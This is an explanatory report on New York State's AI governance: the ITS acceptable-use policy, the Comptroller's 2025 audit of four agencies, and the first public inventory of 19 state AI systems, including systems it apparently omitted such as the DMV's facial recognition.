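In January 2024, five months before the Legislature passed the LOADinG Act, ITS committed to keeping an inventory of the state's AI systems, which the law now requires. It published the first edition on 30 December 2025, listing 19 systems from 13 of the state's roughly 100 agencies. The list omitted several systems that were already public knowledge.

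### The ITS policy of January 2024

The commitment appears in the NYS Office of Information Technology Services' *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), an eight-page administrative policy. It binds state agencies and the contractors, vendors and local governments that use their systems, but only encourages public authorities to follow it. The February 2025 amendment evidently draws on this policy, since section 103-e has nearly the same definition of AI and the same "directly impact the public" test. Under the policy, each agency applies the test to its own systems in consultation with ITS.

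The policy is stricter on human oversight than the bill the Legislature passed. The bill would have let software decide cases if trained people supervised the process, while the policy bans automated final decisions and requires staff to make every final decision that affects the public. An appendix makes the ban less clear, because its examples of acceptable use include a well-tested system that automates processes "with periodic auditing", which could describe software whose individual decisions nobody checks.

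The policy also requires each agency to

- get approval from its executive, legal and ethics officers before adopting an AI system;
- name an "information owner", who periodically checks the system's output for reliability, safety and fairness;
- tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or other AI;
- assess the system's risks, including those to security and privacy, with the help of a federal framework.

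Agencies do not have to publish these risk assessments or send them to ITS.

Agencies had 180 days to report their systems for the inventory once ITS issued guidance, but the policy set no deadline for the guidance. ITS can also grant exceptions and amend the policy at any time, so the ban on automated final decisions is much less secure than a statutory ban would be.

### What the state's auditors found

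More than a year later, ITS still had no inventory, according to a 3 April 2025 report by State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, the elected official who audits state agencies. His auditors examined the ITS policy and four agencies' use of AI between January 2019 and November 2024, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. *New York State's Comptroller Thomas P. DiNapoli issues the second in a series* (2025), a post on the legal blog NYPPL, reprints DiNapoli's press release summarizing the findings.

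ITS officials told the auditors that they learned of an AI system when an agency asked to buy one or sought technical support. The officials considered agencies responsible for their own risk assessments and human oversight, and ITS had no way of checking that either took place. None of the four agencies had a formal list of its AI systems, had audited them for accuracy and bias, or had trained staff on those risks.

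The Office for the Aging gave older people a voice-activated companion device that starts conversations and remembers what users tell it. The office showed the auditors surveys reporting a 95% reduction in loneliness among users in 2023. But it had been unsure whether the AI policy covered the device, and only the user oversaw the conversations. The office relied on the vendor to keep the device's responses accurate and appropriate, although the contract did not require this. The vendor also owned the recordings.

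The corrections department used voice recognition to detect prisoners who made calls under someone else's identification number. Deputy Comptroller Tina Kim told a local television station that staff checked the software's matches but kept no data on its mistakes (WRGB's *Comptroller*). Without that data, the department could not tell whether the software wrongly flagged some groups more often than others.

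The auditors could not determine whether the system they reviewed at the Department of Transportation was AI. The vendor used AI for other clients but said the department's version had none.

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had the best program of the four, in Kim's view, with its own policies and an AI committee. But it had written its own definition of AI, decided that its facial recognition software didn't meet it, and so exempted the software from its AI safeguards. The DMV had not consulted ITS, whose definition expressly includes computer vision. This is the audit's most useful finding for judging the inventory, because it shows that even a relatively careful agency may leave out an important system if it can define AI for itself.

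The other three agencies generally accepted the recommendations. The DMV agreed to them too, but disputed the findings. It cited its procedures for testing its document-checking system and maintained that facial recognition was not AI. ITS said it was considering improvements and preparing training materials. Its spokesperson, Scott Reif, told Government Technology that the state's first chief AI officer, Shreya Amin, whom ITS had appointed a month earlier, was already working to strengthen governance.

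ITS had revised its policy in March 2025 in response to the findings, presumably after seeing a draft. DiNapoli welcomed the revision and the new disclosure law in an op-ed reprinted in NYPPL's *New York state needs better oversight* (2025). But he called them "not enough" because agencies still lacked specific procedures for testing accuracy and fairness, as Finger Lakes Daily News also reported. He planned to propose a bill requiring regular independent audits of agencies' AI.

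### The first inventory

Agencies began reporting to ITS in March 2025, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, Zou's (2026) investigation for the news site New York Focus. That was about four months before section 103-e took effect, so ITS started collecting entries under its own policy.

The state's catalogue record, *NYS AI Systems Inventory* (2025), lists five kinds of information: the agency, the vendor, the product, its main AI capability, and a description of its purpose and use. Section 103-e expressly requires only a system's purpose and uses. Vendors' names are a useful addition because readers can use them to look for contracts, lawsuits and other governments' experience with the product. The record lists no field for the date a system came into use, its error rate or the role of human reviewers.

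The entries that Zou describes vary widely:

- The Department of State uses Google Translate to translate forms.
- The Office for the Aging provides its AI companions.
- The DMV has one tool for verifying documents and another for translating forms.
- The Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services monitors threats with a platform called Dataminr.
- The Labor Department uses the hiring platform Eightfold to match job seekers with openings.
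- The Higher Education Services Corporation, which handles student aid, uses AI-generated narration in instructional materials.

Some of these agencies seem to have reported more than the law requires. The inventory includes narration for instructional materials, which probably has little influence on anyone's safety, welfare or rights, but omits the DMV's facial recognition.

The inventory excludes "back-office or purely internal AI tools", according to a note published with it. This could easily mislead agencies, because section 103-e covers systems according to what they influence, whether or not the public sees them. A model that ranks benefit claims for fraud investigators is back-office software, but it can determine whose payment is delayed. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, made the same point to Zou. Her examples were software that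 prioritizes permit applications, flags cases for investigation or helps triage child welfare reports.

The inventory also carries a warning that ITS has not "independently validated" the entries, so their descriptions are the agencies' own.

ITS director Dru Rai presented the inventory to legislators at a budget hearing on 12 February 2026. In *Testimony of Dru Rai*, Rai (2026) called it the state's first and cited it as evidence of a commitment to transparency, but did not say how many systems it listed. Under questioning, Rai acknowledged that 19 systems seemed low and guessed that the list was "smaller than it should be", but was not sure whether this was because ITS had withheld entries over safety or privacy concerns.

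ITS guidelines let agencies request such withholding, but Zou could not determine how often it happened. ITS could publish the number of withheld systems without identifying any of them. Readers would then know how much of the shortfall was due to withholding and how much to agencies that reported nothing.

### Systems missing from the inventory

Zou compared the inventory with contract records and agencies' own publicity and found gaps in several areas. Some of these gaps are stronger evidence than others that an agency broke the rules.

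**Facial recognition at the DMV.** The department has used facial recognition software since 2010, according to Zou, or 2008, according to WRGB, to catch people who apply for licenses under false identities. The software meets the legal test because computer vision is one of the statute's examples of AI and a match can lead to a fraud investigation. ITS might have withheld the entry on law enforcement grounds, but that would protect little because the DMV's use of the software is public knowledge. More likely, the department still does not consider the software AI. It did not respond to Zou's questions.

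The State Police do not appear in the inventory, although other reports describe their heavy investment in AI over the past decade. Contract records show that they use Dataminr, the same threat monitor that the homeland security division disclosed. Dataminr has drawn criticism for the surveillance of protesters.

A spokesperson said that the police use Dataminr "for notifications only, not for criminal investigations". That use might fall outside the test if the alerts have no real influence on what officers do. But alerts about threats seem likely to affect where officers go, and the functioning of emergency services is one of the statute's examples. The spokesperson also said that the department follows the state's AI policy when it uses its AI systems. At least in its 2024 version, that policy applied only to systems that could directly impact the public, the same systems that agencies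 have to report. ITS may have withheld entries as law enforcement records, but neither ITS nor the police would clarify whether the department had submitted any.

The Office of Children and Family Services has publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers, but the office does not appear in the inventory. Zou argues that the reporting duty should cover contractors. The 2024 policy covered contractors that used an agency's technology, but section 103-e refers to "state agency" systems, and it is unclear whether that includes a subcontractor's software. The office could also argue that a training tool is internal, but that argument would fail if the software's assessments influenced how caseworkers handled particular families.

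At least seven county social services departments use AI chatbots to help handle calls about changes in eligibility for food aid and other benefits. These chatbots have the best claim to an exemption because counties are not state agencies, and a chatbot that answers general questions may not "meaningfully influence" a decision. A wrong answer could still discourage an eligible person from applying. Onondaga County told Zou that it would take part in the next round of reporting and had notified the state's benefits agency about its chatbot. The other six counties did not respond.

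The Division of Criminal Justice Services' LETECH program pays for local police technology such as drones, gunshot detectors and AI-powered license plate readers. Hochul announced another $75 million for it in July 2026. People in several communities have opposed the plate readers, partly because local police have used the camera feeds to help federal immigration agencies.

The division said ITS had determined that the division used no products meeting the state's definition of AI. It also said it does not track whether grant recipients use AI. Omitting equipment that local police own and operate is probably lawful, so the state can pay for an AI system that no state office has to list. The division's own intelligence hubs are a harder case because they receive data from this equipment. If they used AI to analyze that data, the software would belong in the inventory.

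### Unclear rules and missing checks

Langevin attributes the gaps mainly to ambiguous rules. She told Zou that agencies could reasonably reach different conclusions about the same kind of system, and recommended a clearer definition, specific procedures and guidance for each sector. These changes would help with chatbots and caseworker training, but would probably do less about facial recognition, which the definition already covers and which the auditors had raised with the DMV. In that case ITS needs to challenge the agency, and section 103-e lets it demand information.

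The February 2025 amendment, which Gonzalez sponsored, created both the public inventory and the state's power to withhold information from it. Gonzalez blamed Hochul for weakening the transparency rules, and Zou's article supports this criticism with the mistaken claim that the law signed in late 2024 lets the state redact the inventory.

Her criticism is still largely right. The bill as passed covered more than AI, so the DMV would have had to assess its facial recognition software even if it did not consider the software AI.

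Reif defended the state's "extraordinary record" on transparent use of AI and told Zou that ITS had recently given agencies more documentation and training to improve their reports. Reif did not describe the training or say which agencies have to report or how many had submitted systems in 2025. Rai had described a separate pilot in which nearly 1,000 state workers took an AI course and tried an approved AI tool. The pilot may have addressed some of the auditors' concerns about training, but Rai presented it as a way to help staff use AI rather than to help agencies identify the systems they must report.

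Other governments have had similar trouble. California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, despite public controversies over several programs. In New York City, where agencies must report their algorithmic tools each year, DiNapoli's auditors found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI governance in 2023. By August 2026 the city had only partly carried out their recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

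Both Gonzalez and Langevin considered the federal inventory more successful. Federal agencies must determine whether a system could harm people's civil rights, privacy, health or safety, and they review higher-impact uses in several stages. New York agencies make a single judgment about whether to report a system, and ITS does not validate what they submit.

### Disclosed tools in legal disputes

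Zou found that three of the disclosed tools have been the subject of legal disputes. Eightfold faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening of job applicants. A class action alleging voice theft involves the narration that the student aid agency uses. A privacy dispute over software that the Office for People With Developmental Disabilities uses to check for distracted driving ended in a $4.25 million settlement in 2025. Zou does not report that any of these claims was against a state agency, and the allegations against Eightfold do not establish that it treated New York's job seekers unfairly.

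The lawsuit against Eightfold raises the question of who should act when a vendor is accused of wrongdoing. Gonzalez asked Rai about the company at the February hearing. Referring to the Labor Department, Rai replied, "We are there to help, but they are responsible for taking the risk." The department told Zou that it had completed a risk assessment to ensure that Eightfold complied with the state's policy, but did not say whether it had taken extra precautions because of the lawsuit. Agencies do not have to publish risk assessments, so job seekers must rely on the department's word that this one was adequate.

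### The June 2026 revision and the second round

ITS revised its policy again in June 2026, moving closer to Rai's position. Agencies now assess the risks of AI tools largely on their own. Zou reports that ITS deleted a provision that would have required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess their tools jointly with ITS. The January 2024 policy had no such provision, so ITS probably added it in March 2025, when it was responding to the auditors. The deletion removed one of the few outside checks on an agency's judgment of its own software.

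The revision also changed who must report to the inventory, from "state entities" to "state agencies". ITS has not clarified whether "state agencies" includes bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs New York City's subways and buses. The 2024 policy was already not binding on public authorities, so the change may have little practical effect. In any case, ITS cannot use a policy to exempt an agency from section 103-e.

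ITS is due to publish the second inventory on 30 December 2026. As of early December, the number of agencies that had met the October reporting deadline was not public. Onondaga County's chatbot may appear for the first time. The DMV's facial recognition will be a better test of whether ITS now questions what agencies leave out.

It is also unclear how many agencies have published their separate lists of employment tools. The law does not require any office to collect the lists, so checking compliance means searching roughly 100 websites. Even a complete set might omit a tool like Eightfold, because the lists cover only software that materially automates or replaces human decisions, and the Labor Department describes Eightfold as a way to "augment" its job matching.
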